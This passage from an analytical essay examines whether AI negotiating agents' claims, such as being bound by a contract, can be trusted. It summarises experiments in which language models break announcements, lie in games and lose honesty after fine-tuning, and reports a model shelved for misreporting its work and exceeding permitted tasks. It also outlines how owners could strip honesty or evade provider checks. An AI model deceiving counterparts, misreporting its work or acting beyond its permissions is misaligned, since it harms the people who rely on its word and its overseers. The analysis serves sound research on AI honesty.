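| 50% | 58% | 30% | 30% | 6 |
| 80% | 72% | 26% | None | 5.3 |
| All | 90% | 22% | – | 4.5 |

If half of the managers are credulous, the others refuse more often, and leaders lie no more than before. The credulous managers get an average payoff of 6, the same as if they refused everyone. Once more than about 65% are credulous, the others can't offset them even by refusing every claim, so more leaders lie and the credulous managers' average payoff falls.

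The protection in the second row holds only if leaders cannot recognise a credulous manager. If they can, a leader facing one knows her claim will work, and 90% of unbound leaders will lie to him however sceptical the other managers are. A manager who is new to the industry or known for settling early should therefore give such claims less weight than his experienced colleagues do.

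## Honesty in trained AI agents

Suppose the house seller uses an AI agent, a language model, to negotiate with buyers by message. The agent writes that it can't accept less than $19,000 because a contract would then require its client to forfeit $5,000. The buyer needs to know how often such an agent would make this claim if there were no contract.

Developers train a model by adjusting it so that the responses they prefer become more likely. If they prefer truthful responses, the model acquires trained honesty, a tendency to avoid false statements. Unlike a lying cost, this is not an amount that the speaker weighs against the gain from lying. Training only makes some sentences unlikely in some circumstances. A lie worth $100,000 to the client may be no more likely than a lie worth $1,000, while a small change in the agent's instructions may make either of them common. (Whether a model feels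 any reluctance to lie is a separate question, and the buyer doesn't have to settle it.)

A model's honesty is also easier to measure than a person's. Anyone with access to a model can put it through the same negotiation a thousand times, which is impossible with a human seller, and thousands of sellers may be using identical copies of that model.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model Claude to have. An online essay, *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, quotes the document's main rule on honesty: honesty is not a hard constraint but is meant to work much like one, and Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with".

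"Anyone" includes the buyer. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for the parties Claude acts for, which are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on the model and the users. A buyer on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, but under the constitution Claude should still be honest and considerate towards him, without representing his interests. This rules out inventing a contract, even if a homeowner tells Claude to.

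Claude's honesty rule covers deception as well as lies, so it should also stop an agent from using literally true statements to suggest a contract that doesn't exist. Many people who dislike lying are willing to do that. But Claude may withhold information, so an agent whose client has signed nothing can decline to discuss contracts. What the buyer learns from that silence depends on how readily agents with real contracts mention them.

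It is less clear how the rule applies to a bluff that both sides expect. Anthropic makes an exception for what it calls performative assertions, such as arguing as devil's advocate or speaking as a character. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi describes following a similar code that also allows false statements in games like Diplomacy, where the players have agreed to them. If haggling counts as such a game, an agent authorized to pay $15 could say "$12 is all I will offer", as the American Bar Association allows lawyers to do. Claiming to have a contract that does not exist would be much harder to excuse.

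OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The *Model Spec* (2025) says that, by default, the model should not mislead the user. This rule protects the homeowner from her own agent more clearly than it protects the buyer.

OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour. It encourages businesses that build on the models to do the same, but doesn't require it. So a buyer can read what OpenAI asked of the model, but may not know what instructions the seller's software company added.

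A model may not follow the rules published for it. *SpecEval* (2025) treats the match between published rules and models' behaviour as something researchers have to measure. For commitment claims, the nearest evidence comes from games in which models announce what they will do.

### Breaking an announcement that someone else wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models in six games. In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes all their tokens, but each player earns more by contributing none.

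The prompt contained the rules, what the model had "publicly announced", what the others had announced, and a request for the model's actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Shi and colleagues assigned these announcements to the models so that every model faced the same situations. By the definition used here, a model that departed from an assigned announcement was not lying, because it had made no statement of its own.

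The assignment also makes the 56.6% look worse than it is. Three of the games offered two options and the other three offered six, and the numbers of test cases imply that each option was assigned as the announcement equally often. A model that ignored its announcement would therefore contradict it half the time in the two-option games and five times in six in the six-option games, or 66.7% on average, which was GPT-5-mini's rate. The average of 56.6% is what we would see if the models stuck to the announcement in about 15% of cases and ignored it in the rest.

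The models' written reasoning supports this interpretation. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model broke its announcement, and for most models it found little sign that they were aware of doing so. They concluded that the models were mostly optimising their payoffs without reflection. However, written reasoning may leave out part of what produced the choice.

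Some models did take the announcement into account. In the token game, a model that ignored it would break it 83% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke it 46% of the time, and Qwen3-30B never did, although Qwen3-30B would have earned more by contributing nothing.

Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. Vanberg's experiment with people gives reason for caution, because his dictators gave little weight to a promise that someone else had made. A model may likewise give little weight to an assigned announcement, even if it would keep one it made itself.

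### Breaking an announcement of one's own

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Five agents played each game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others in turn, and then chose what to do. Before the next round, the agents saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another.

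The table covers groups of five copies of the same model. The figures in brackets show the clearest lies as a percentage of all announcements. In these cases, the agent privately planned something different from what it announced and then broke its announcement. In most of the other broken announcements, the agent announced what it had planned and then did something else.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
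|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a restaurant bill | 97% (97%) | 27% (26%) | 98% (98%) |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% (16%) | 37% (27%) | 99% (99%) |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% (40%) | 54% (48%) | 10% (3%) |
| Volunteering so that others needn't | 29% (1%) | 62% (28%) | 66% (57%) |
| Contributing tokens to a pool | 26% (24%) | 20% (18%) | 88% (83%) |
| Matching the group's lowest effort | 15% (12%) | 0% (0%) | 25% (19%) |
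| Average of the six | 48% (32%) | 33% (24%) | 64% (60%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Depending on the game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, and Llama-4-Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6%. Testing either model in one game would have revealed little about how it behaved in another.

Claude's perfect record in the effort game is weak evidence of an aversion to lying, because Claude gave up nothing by being honest. Everyone in that game earns a reward set by the lowest effort in the group, so an agent that announces full effort and then does less earns less for itself if the others do as they said.

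The restaurant game does offer a temptation. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each ends up with 3.00 points, and if all order the expensive one, each gets 2.00. A single diner who orders the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one gets 6.80 and leaves them with 1.80 each. In the first round, every Claude agent broke its announcement. In the second round only 6% did, but the agents were no more cooperative. They had started to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish, so their earnings stayed at 2.00.

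Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements in the same game, but in the opposite direction. They announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 on average, close to the highest average the group could reach. Like Nick on *Golden Balls*, they announced a selfish choice and made a generous one. A raw count of broken announcements groups them with the GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered the expensive dish.

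The first round is the best guide to a negotiation between strangers, because the agents had no reputation to protect and no past behavior to judge each other by. Averaged over the six games, GPT-5.2 broke 64% of its announcements in the first round, Claude 66% and Llama 81%. GPT-5.2 and Claude were much more honest in later rounds of the games with tokens, as was Claude in the restaurant game, but a buyer who meets an agent only once doesn't benefit from that.

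These rates are hard to reconcile with a rule that Claude should basically never lie. Claude planned about a quarter of its announcements to be false and then acted against them. The rule may have only a limited effect on the model's behaviour. Alternatively, the prompt put the agents in "a strategic game" and told them to maximise their outcome, which may have made the announcements resemble moves in the board game Diplomacy. Shi and colleagues didn't test prompts that asked for honesty, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

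Either explanation should worry the buyer. If framing a negotiation as a game is enough to switch off trained honesty, a seller can do it with one line of instructions. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates of deception outside the conditions they tested. The private plans are also text that the model generated, and may not reflect how it made its choice.

### When the listener is also a model

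The buyer may also use an agent, possibly from a different developer. When Shi and colleagues mixed models within a group, the models responded to announcements in incompatible ways. Llama tended to adjust its choice to what the others announced, as if the announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated them as cheap talk.

In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82, while they earned 2.37 each. In the reverse arrangement, a single Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99 a round. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

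Llama did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. It earned 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and lost 0.10 among Claude agents. The extra information hurt Llama because it took the announcements at face value. The gaps were smaller in the token game and mostly small in the effort and volunteering games, because in these games trusting an announcement doesn't transfer money so directly to the agent that made it.

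Claude and GPT-5.2 agents fared better together. In the first round of the restaurant game, both announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5. Their earnings stayed at 2.00 throughout. The announcements had become reliable, but only because the agents now announced a choice that neither had reason to doubt.

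### Whether a message holds the model that sent it

An agent's messages might commit it to a course of action, as promises did for some of the students in Santa Barbara. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied something close to this in four small open-weight models. Pairs of agents played simple games for ten rounds, and in half of the pairs, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice.

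Messages made the agents change their choice between rounds less often, 18.9% of the time instead of 63.8%. With messages, they also made the cooperative choice more often and earned more on average.

The researchers measured whether an agent stuck to its choice, not whether it did what it had announced. The large average drop in switching comes mostly from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched in more than nine rounds out of ten when they couldn't talk. For the other two, messages lowered the switching rate by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

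In a follow-up test that is more informative about commitment, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from the games and varied the text the agent saw just before it chose. Showing Qwen its own public message lowered the expected rate of switching by 4.7 points, while showing it unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4. Filler also had a larger effect than the agent's own message in Falcon and Granite, and neither had much effect in Gemma. So the agent's message to its partner seems to have had no special influence on its choice. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

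### Exaggerating a fact

The models discussed so far announced what they would do, whereas the seller's agent reports a fact about a contract. The closest evidence on such reports comes from an experiment on advice. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave a model a number between 0 and 1 that the listener couldn't see. The listener wanted to choose an action that matched the number, but the model earned most if the action was somewhat higher. The model's bias is the size of this difference.

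In Crawford and Sobel's model of rough but credible statements, if the speaker's bias is 0.12, the most a listener can learn in equilibrium is whether the speaker's number is above or below 0.26. If the bias is 0.01, the speaker can credibly place the number in one of seven intervals.

The eight models reported the true number plus their own bias. If the number was 0.50 and the bias 0.12, a typical message was "0.62". When the bias was zero, they reported the number exactly. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number, so the messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows. Asking the models to be honest, or to maximise their payoff, made almost no difference.

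Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The more capable models then often stated the correct intervals (Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages), while the others never did. But even the more capable models never played this way without the hint, and doing so usually lowered their payoff against a listener who had learned to interpret their messages.

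This looks honest if the listener subtracts the bias. But "0.62" is false if it means that the number is 0.62, and a listener who takes it literally will choose exactly the action the model was supposed to prefer. A selfish adviser with a gullible client would send the same message, so the experiment can't tell us whether the models were being open about their bias or just naming the action they were supposed to prefer.

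The difference is large when a speaker wants to be believed completely, as an unbound union leader does. A model in her position that added its bias to the truth would always claim to be fully bound. A model acting for a leader who really was fully bound would make the same claim, so the manager would learn nothing from it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues studied only biases of up to 0.12 and caution that their results don't show how the models would behave if vagueness were advantageous.

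### Asking a machine to lie

A seller who uses an agent doesn't have to lie herself, so her aversion to lying may restrain her less, for instance if she only has to ask the agent for the best possible price.

Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are less honest when they delegate to a machine in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Participants rolled a die in private, and about 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves did so honestly. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. When they could do this by setting a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, without having to tell the machine to lie, fewer than one in five chose full honesty.

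In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to a language model or to another person. They didn't consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked people to. But the models were far more likely than people to carry out an instruction to cheat fully. Adding a warning against cheating to the models' instructions reduced their compliance but usually didn't stop it, even when the warning mentioned the specific task.

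This is the fairest comparison between human and machine honesty in this section, because people and models received the same kind of instructions for the same task. The announcement games don't allow a fair comparison. In Serra-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people with a reason to mislead their partner broke their announcement, which is close to the average for the models in the April study of assigned announcements. The similarity means little, because the people chose their announcements from two sentences, played for money and weren't told to maximise it.

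When a seller delegates to an AI agent, the buyer has to rely on the agent's honesty instead of the seller's. Even if about half of unbound sellers would refuse to invent a contract themselves, some of that half may still tell an agent to get as much as it can. Whether the agent then invents a contract depends on how its model was trained. A human agent might refuse to cheat, and buyers may be used to relying on that.

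### What a buyer could learn from tests

None of these experiments asked a model to claim falsely that its client was bound. Researchers could test this directly at little cost. They could give an agent a house to sell, tell it in some runs that the owner has signed a contract and in others that she hasn't, and count how often it mentions a contract that doesn't exist. They could also vary the commission, the amount at stake and the instructions. If they used Gneezy's amounts and two messages, they would learn whether a model's lying depends on the gain and the harm, as people's did.

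Tests of this kind could give much stronger evidence than any experiment with people. Suppose an agent invents no contract in 1,000 runs. We could then be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.3%. If agents with real contracts always mention them, the likelihood ratio would be more than 300. Even if only one seller in a hundred has signed a contract, a buyer who hears the agent claim one should then think there is about a 77% chance that the claim is true. The best honesty oath from the tax game would raise that chance to only about 5%.

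But the test covers only the instructions the researchers used. Suppose half of unbound sellers give their agents plain instructions, and those agents never invent a contract. The other half tell their agents to treat the sale as a game and win, and those agents invent one 60% of the time. Overall, 30% of unbound sellers' agents would then make the false claim. The ratio would drop to about 3.3, and the buyer's estimate would be about 3% instead of 77%.

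The buyer could ask to see the agent's instructions, but the seller can show him a false copy as easily as she can claim a false contract. A company that ran the agents for both sides could set the instructions and publish them. That would help if the buyer trusted the company and every seller used the developer's released model without further training.

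## Whether fine-tuning would empty an AI agent's claims

A seller can also fine-tune the model, training it further after it is finished. This can alter the model's dispositions, and a seller who profits from invented contracts has an obvious reason to do it. A sceptical buyer might therefore doubt the agent's claims.

1. An owner who gains from false claims will want an agent that makes them.
2. Removing an agent's trained honesty is cheap.
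3. The buyer can't tell an altered agent from an unaltered one.
4. So he should assume that the agent is altered and ignore its claims.

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. Even if some owners alter their agents cheaply and in secret, the credibility of a claim depends on how many do so. If only one unbound seller in a hundred used an altered agent and the rest were honest, the buyer should still believe most claims he heard.

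### What owners want from an agent

Suppose a union federation uses one agent in all its wage negotiations. In one negotiation out of five, the members have voted to strike. In the other four they haven't, but claiming they had would win them a raise if the manager believed it. If managers can't tell whether an agent would lie, the federation does best with one that claims a strike vote every time.

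The federation would prefer an honest agent if managers could tell whether an agent had been altered. An agent known to be honest wins the raise whenever there has been a vote, and backs down otherwise. Managers would refuse an agent they knew to be altered, because after hearing its claim they would still put the chance of a real vote at 20%, so members who had voted would have to strike. In the four out of five negotiations without a vote, the altered agent would win nothing either. An owner therefore wants a dishonest agent only if she can hide its dishonesty.

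Heller and Sturrock (2020), in *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, reached a related conclusion about promises. In their model, two partners each promise a level of effort on a joint project, from 0 to 1, and then choose how much effort to make. A partner who puts in x while the other puts in y earns

xy − cx²/2

where c measures how costly effort is. When c is above 1, each partner does best by putting in a little less than the other. If promises have no force, effort falls to zero and both earn nothing. Heller and Sturrock then give each partner a cost of breaking her word, equal to λ/2 times the square of the gap between promise and effort. Their formulas give the following results when c is 1.1 and both partners have the same λ.

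| Aversion to breaking promises (λ) | Effort promised | Effort made | Earnings of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 7.7 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If partners don't mind breaking promises, their promises are worthless. If they mind very much, they know they will have to do almost exactly what they say, so each tries to promise slightly less than the other until neither promises anything. Between these extremes, a promise is firm enough to get the other partner to put in effort, and that partner is still flexible enough to respond.

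Heller and Sturrock then let people gradually adopt the λ of whoever earns most. As long as effort isn't too costly, the only stable state in which everyone has the same λ puts it at the top of the middle range, just under 7.8 in this example. This is a strong aversion, though they call it intermediate. A partner who promised full effort and made none would bear a cost of almost 4, about nine times what either partner earns.

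The paper also applies the result to owners who pick agents to play for them. An owner receives the earnings and doesn't feel the agent's aversion to breaking a promise, yet she would still choose an agent with an intermediate λ, because the other side works harder for an agent whose promises it can believe.

This probably doesn't carry over to our union federation. In the model, each partner sees the other's λ before the game starts. An owner who could secretly set her agent's λ to zero would keep the other side's effort and put in less herself. With c at 1.1, this would raise her earnings by only about 1%, so even a small cost of altering the agent might deter her. If many owners did it anyway, their partners would come to expect it and stop making an effort. Heller and Sturrock conjecture that an aversion nobody can see might still survive if similar players tend to meet each other, as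 honest agents might in a marketplace that admitted only certain models.

The gain from secret alteration is small in Heller and Sturrock's model because the partners share a project, so a partner who cheats damages something she profits from. An unbound leader whose bluff works gets 10 instead of nothing, and the manager bears the loss. The federation therefore has a much stronger reason to alter its agent than the owners in that model do.

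The cost that Heller and Sturrock study also applies only to announcements about future conduct. An owner could want an agent that always does what it says it will do but also invents facts about the past. The first trait would make its threats credible, and the second would let it win raises for members by claiming they had voted when they had not. Heller and Sturrock's result gives her a reason to want the first trait, provided others can see it, but no reason to avoid the second. For human speakers, the evidence favoured trusting "I have bound myself" somewhat more than "I won't back down". For agents that owners choose, "I won't back down" could deserve more trust.

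### What it takes to remove trained honesty

Most of the evidence on this is indirect. It comes from models that became less honest after researchers trained them to do something else.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and found the same effect in GPT-4o. Misalignment rose on all six of their tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception.

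The effect was less consistent in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 of these models twice each, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned both times. Models usually learned to write the insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

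This should reassure a company that wants to fine-tune a model for its own work and keep it honest. It is less reassuring for our buyer, because a seller who wants an agent to invent contracts has no reason to stop training early and can train that behaviour directly instead of relying on a side effect.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured something closer to lying with a benchmark called MASK, which first asks a model a plain question to find out what it takes to be true, then gives it a reason to say otherwise. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its first answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on correct or incorrect material from three fields. On one part of the benchmark, the model scored 56.9 for honesty after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. For medical advice,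 the scores were 55.1 and 38.0.

The results varied. On another part of MASK, fine-tuning on wrong mathematics did not lower honesty. On a second benchmark, the model deceived about 27% of the time both before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on badly insecure code. Fine-tuning on severely wrong medical advice raised the rate to 34%.

Hu and colleagues also mixed bad examples into an ordinary training set. When 1% of the examples contained bad medical advice, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, fell by 25%, while that of the Llama model fell by 8%. Mixtures with 5% to 20% of bad examples barely changed either model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. An agent can therefore lose much of its honesty without becoming noticeably worse at the other abilities tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that 1% to 5%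 of bad data can induce substantial dishonesty, and that cleaner data reduces the dishonesty.

A model's honesty can also be raised after training has lowered it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice lowered its MASK honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, in a direction associated with honesty, then raised the score to between 75% and 79%. Whoever controls a model can evidently raise or lower its honesty without much difficulty.

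### Training an agent to sell

An owner who only wants a persuasive agent may end up with a dishonest one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open-weight models write sales pitches for real products. Another model played 20 customers, each with a different personality, who chose between pairs of pitches. They trained the two models on the winning pitches and, in a second version, also trained the models to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts.

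They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false claims. In one case, a model trained this way advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained a misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments as well |
|---|---|---|---|
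| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods increased in five of the six rows, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, though in their tables those two figures come from different training methods. The absolute rates matter more to a buyer. If agents invented contracts as often as the worst sales model misdescribed products, the likelihood ratio would be 1/0.026, or about 38, compared with about 44 before the training. A buyer who thought one seller in five was bound would be 91% sure after hearing the claim, instead of 92%.

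However, the experiment probably understates how much competition would encourage false claims in bargaining. The models went through a single round of training, and a false detail about a watch case probably doesn't sell many more watches. In a negotiation, the invented contract wins the money, so training on winning messages should favour it much more strongly.

### Open models, closed models and a shelved one

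People can modify an open-weight model without going through a provider. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 such models against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised its score for complying with harmful requests above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Five of the models had defences designed to resist tampering.

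Hossain and colleagues measured whether models refused harmful requests, and a model that has stopped refusing may still be honest. But developers train models to refuse and to be honest in similar ways, so honesty is probably not much harder to remove, as the evidence from small models also suggests.

The provider of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own computers. An owner can fine-tune the model only through the provider, if at all, and the provider can inspect her training data, test the result and refuse to run it. These controls make it harder to train a model to deceive, but they don't always prevent it. Researchers made GPT-4o, a closed model, more deceptive by training it on code. Hossain and colleagues also cite work in which researchers designed harmful training data to get past providers' filters.

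A determined owner can avoid a provider's limits by choosing an open-weight model. She gives up little, since Hossain and colleagues put the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. The limits therefore help the buyer only if he can tell that he is dealing with that provider's model.

A provider also doesn't always get the honesty it wants. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's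 release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company will keep the underlying base model, look for the cause and train for the right behaviour.

The episode shows that a developer may give up a release over dishonesty, at least when the people deceived are its own users. Owners have reason for caution too. A seller who wants her agent to lie to buyers still wants it to tell her the truth about what it offered them. In some experiments, training on one narrow kind of falsehood made models dishonest in unrelated situations, so an agent trained to invent contracts may also misreport its offers to her. None of these experiments tested whether training can make an agent lie to buyers and stay honest with its owner. If it can't, a seller who alters her agent pays for the training and also loses the ability to rely on its reports.

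### Knowing which model is speaking

An agent can say that it is an unaltered copy of a well-known model, but an altered agent can say the same thing. The claim is again cheap talk, so the buyer needs a third party to verify it, just as Schelling's healthy man needed a reputable doctor. For a closed model, the natural third party is the provider, which could attach a digital signature to each message certifying which model wrote it. The buyer could check the signature without trusting the seller. Vouching for a model that the seller runs on her own computer is harder, because the buyer would need evidence of which software that computer was running.

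The buyer might try to recognise an altered agent by questioning it. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), simple attempts to train a model to lie may produce only simple deception, closer to a reflex than a strategy. An agent that has only learned to say "there is a contract" might contradict itself when the buyer asks when its client signed it and how much she would forfeit. But according to the same paper, training might instead lead a model to adopt deception as a general strategy, so the buyer can't count on facing the simpler kind.

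If signatures became common, buyers would distrust an unsigned claim, much as they distrust silence when every bound seller speaks up. This would hurt honest sellers who ran open-weight models, since they would have no signature to show.

The seller can get round even a perfect signature in several ways, including through the instructions she gives her agent. The games run by Shi and colleagues suggest that the buyer can learn little from a model's name about how it will behave in a particular negotiation, so the provider would have to certify the instructions too. A seller won't want to publish them if they contain her real lowest price, but the provider could confirm that they don't tell the agent to bluff or treat the sale as a game.

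A seller could also ask for many drafts and send only the one she likes. If an unaltered agent invents a contract in only 0.3% of its replies, a seller who privately asked for 300 drafts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one with both a false contract and a genuine signature. To prevent this, the provider would have to sign only the first draft, or state how many drafts the seller had asked for.

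A seller's simplest way to get a false claim from the agent is to misinform it. She types "I have signed a contract and would forfeit $5,000" into its instructions, and the agent repeats this to the buyer. The agent hasn't lied, because it has no reason to think the statement false. The seller has lied, though only to software. Unlike the people in the delegation study who only had to set a goal, she has to state the falsehood herself, and some sellers might refuse. About a third of the Zurich students told the truth to a computer although lying paid better. If a third of unbound sellers likewise refused to mislead their agents, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.5.

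An honest agent that only passes on what its owner tells it is therefore no more reliable than she is. It can be more credible by saying exactly how it knows. "My client tells me she has signed a contract" is about as credible as the client's own word. "I have read a signed contract with this clause in it" is more credible, since a seller who wasn't bound would have to forge a document. Forgery takes effort and may be a crime, so the claim is no longer quite costless. This arrangement would also suit sellers who can't show a confidential contract to the buyer but might be able to show it to an agent that reported only the one fact he needed.

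### How many altered agents it takes

We can now add altered agents to the version of the union example with a gain of 10 and lying costs from 0 to 20. In that version, half of the unbound leaders lied when the manager believed every claim. The manager should still grant the raise only if a claim is at least 30% likely to be true. Suppose a share *a* of the unbound leaders use altered agents, which always claim a strike vote and have no lying cost. The rest behave as before.

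If the manager grants the raise to everyone who claims a vote, the share of unbound speakers who lie is

a + (1 − a) × 0.5

He can afford to believe them as long as this is no more than 58%, so a can be as high as one in six. Beyond that point he has to refuse some claims. If he grants a fraction q of them, speakers with a lying cost below 10q will lie, and he keeps lying at 58% when

a + (1 − a) × 10q/20 = 0.58

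| Unbound speakers who are altered agents | Other unbound speakers who lie | Chance that a claim is true | Claims the manager gives in to | Negotiations that end in a strike | Manager's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 33% | 100% | 0% | 6.4 |
| One in six | 50% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| 25% | 44% | 30% | 89% | 2% | 6 |
| 40% | 31% | 30% | 61% | 8% | 6 |
| 50% | 17% | 30% | 33% | 13% | 6 |
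| 60% | 0% | 29% | 0% | 20% | 6 |
| 100% | – | 20% | 0% | 20% | 6 |

Claims work as well as before until one in six unbound speakers is an altered agent. As that share grows, the manager gives in less often, which discourages human liars, so altered agents partly replace them. Above 58%, altered agents alone make up so many of the claims that the manager refuses them all. At 60%, a claim still raises the chance of a real vote from 20% to 29%, but that is too little to change what he does.

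The manager loses very little in any of these cases. The members who really have voted lose much more, because they have to strike to get a raise they used to win with a claim alone.

These limits depend on who the other speakers are. If all the other unbound speakers used unaltered agents that never lied, the manager could believe every claim until 58% of unbound speakers had altered agents. As before, that limit is much lower if fewer leaders are bound.

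The limit of one in six applies to the share of altered agents among unbound speakers. An owner whose members have voted gains nothing by altering her agent, because it can tell the truth, so altered agents will be more common among unbound speakers. If 10% of all leaders used altered agents and all of them were unbound, the share among unbound leaders would be 12.5%, not far below the limit.

The sceptical buyer could argue more cautiously that he doesn't know the share, so ignoring every claim is safer. The union example partly supports this. Suppose the manager thinks that either no unbound leader uses an altered agent or 60% do. Ignoring every claim gives him 6 in both cases. Believing every claim gives him 6.4 in the first case and about 5 in the second, so he should believe claims only if he is more than about 72% sure that nobody has altered an agent. But this calculation includes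 only the manager's own payoff, and his caution leads to a strike every time there has been a real vote.

### Paying once to lie many times

A human leader bears a lying cost each time she lies, whereas an AI agent's owner pays only once to alter it. A leader with a lying cost of 15 won't lie for a gain of 10, however many times she negotiates. If altering the agent costs its owner 500 in the same units and the manager believes every claim, the owner recovers that cost after 50 false claims that each gain 10, and later false claims cost her nothing more.

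Frequent bargainers therefore have the most to gain from altering an agent. A homeowner with one house to sell wouldn't spend $5,000 on this to gain $1,000 from an invented contract. A property company selling 1,600 houses a year that had no such contract would spend about $3 a house, and would recover the cost if the bluff worked once in every 320 sales. The homeowner could still rent an agent that someone else had already paid to alter, which would spread the cost over many small sellers.

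The manager's scepticism also affects whether altering an agent is worthwhile. If he gives in to only a third of false claims, the owner who paid 500 needs 150 of them to break even. If he ignored every claim, nobody would pay to alter an agent just to bluff him, and the remaining claims would mostly be true. This is also why he couldn't ignore human leaders. So if alteration has any cost, there is no equilibrium in which he always assumes an agent has been altered.

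In practice, the manager might come close to it. Suppose that unaltered agents never lie and that altering an agent costs its owner between 0 and 0.2 per claim, spread over all the owner's negotiations. For the share of altered agents to stay at 58%, he can give in to only about one claim in 85. Claims would still be true 30% of the time, and bound leaders would almost never benefit.

His scepticism would deter owners even less if they altered their agents for other reasons. A company that trains its agent to write more persuasive advertisements may get an agent that also invents contracts, and it wouldn't undo the training just because one cautious manager had stopped believing the agent. An owner who has already paid to alter her agent also has no reason to stop using the altered version. She may still hold back if exposure would damage her reputation in later negotiations, and a large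 owner has more of those to lose, but the lies that succeed are the least likely to be exposed.
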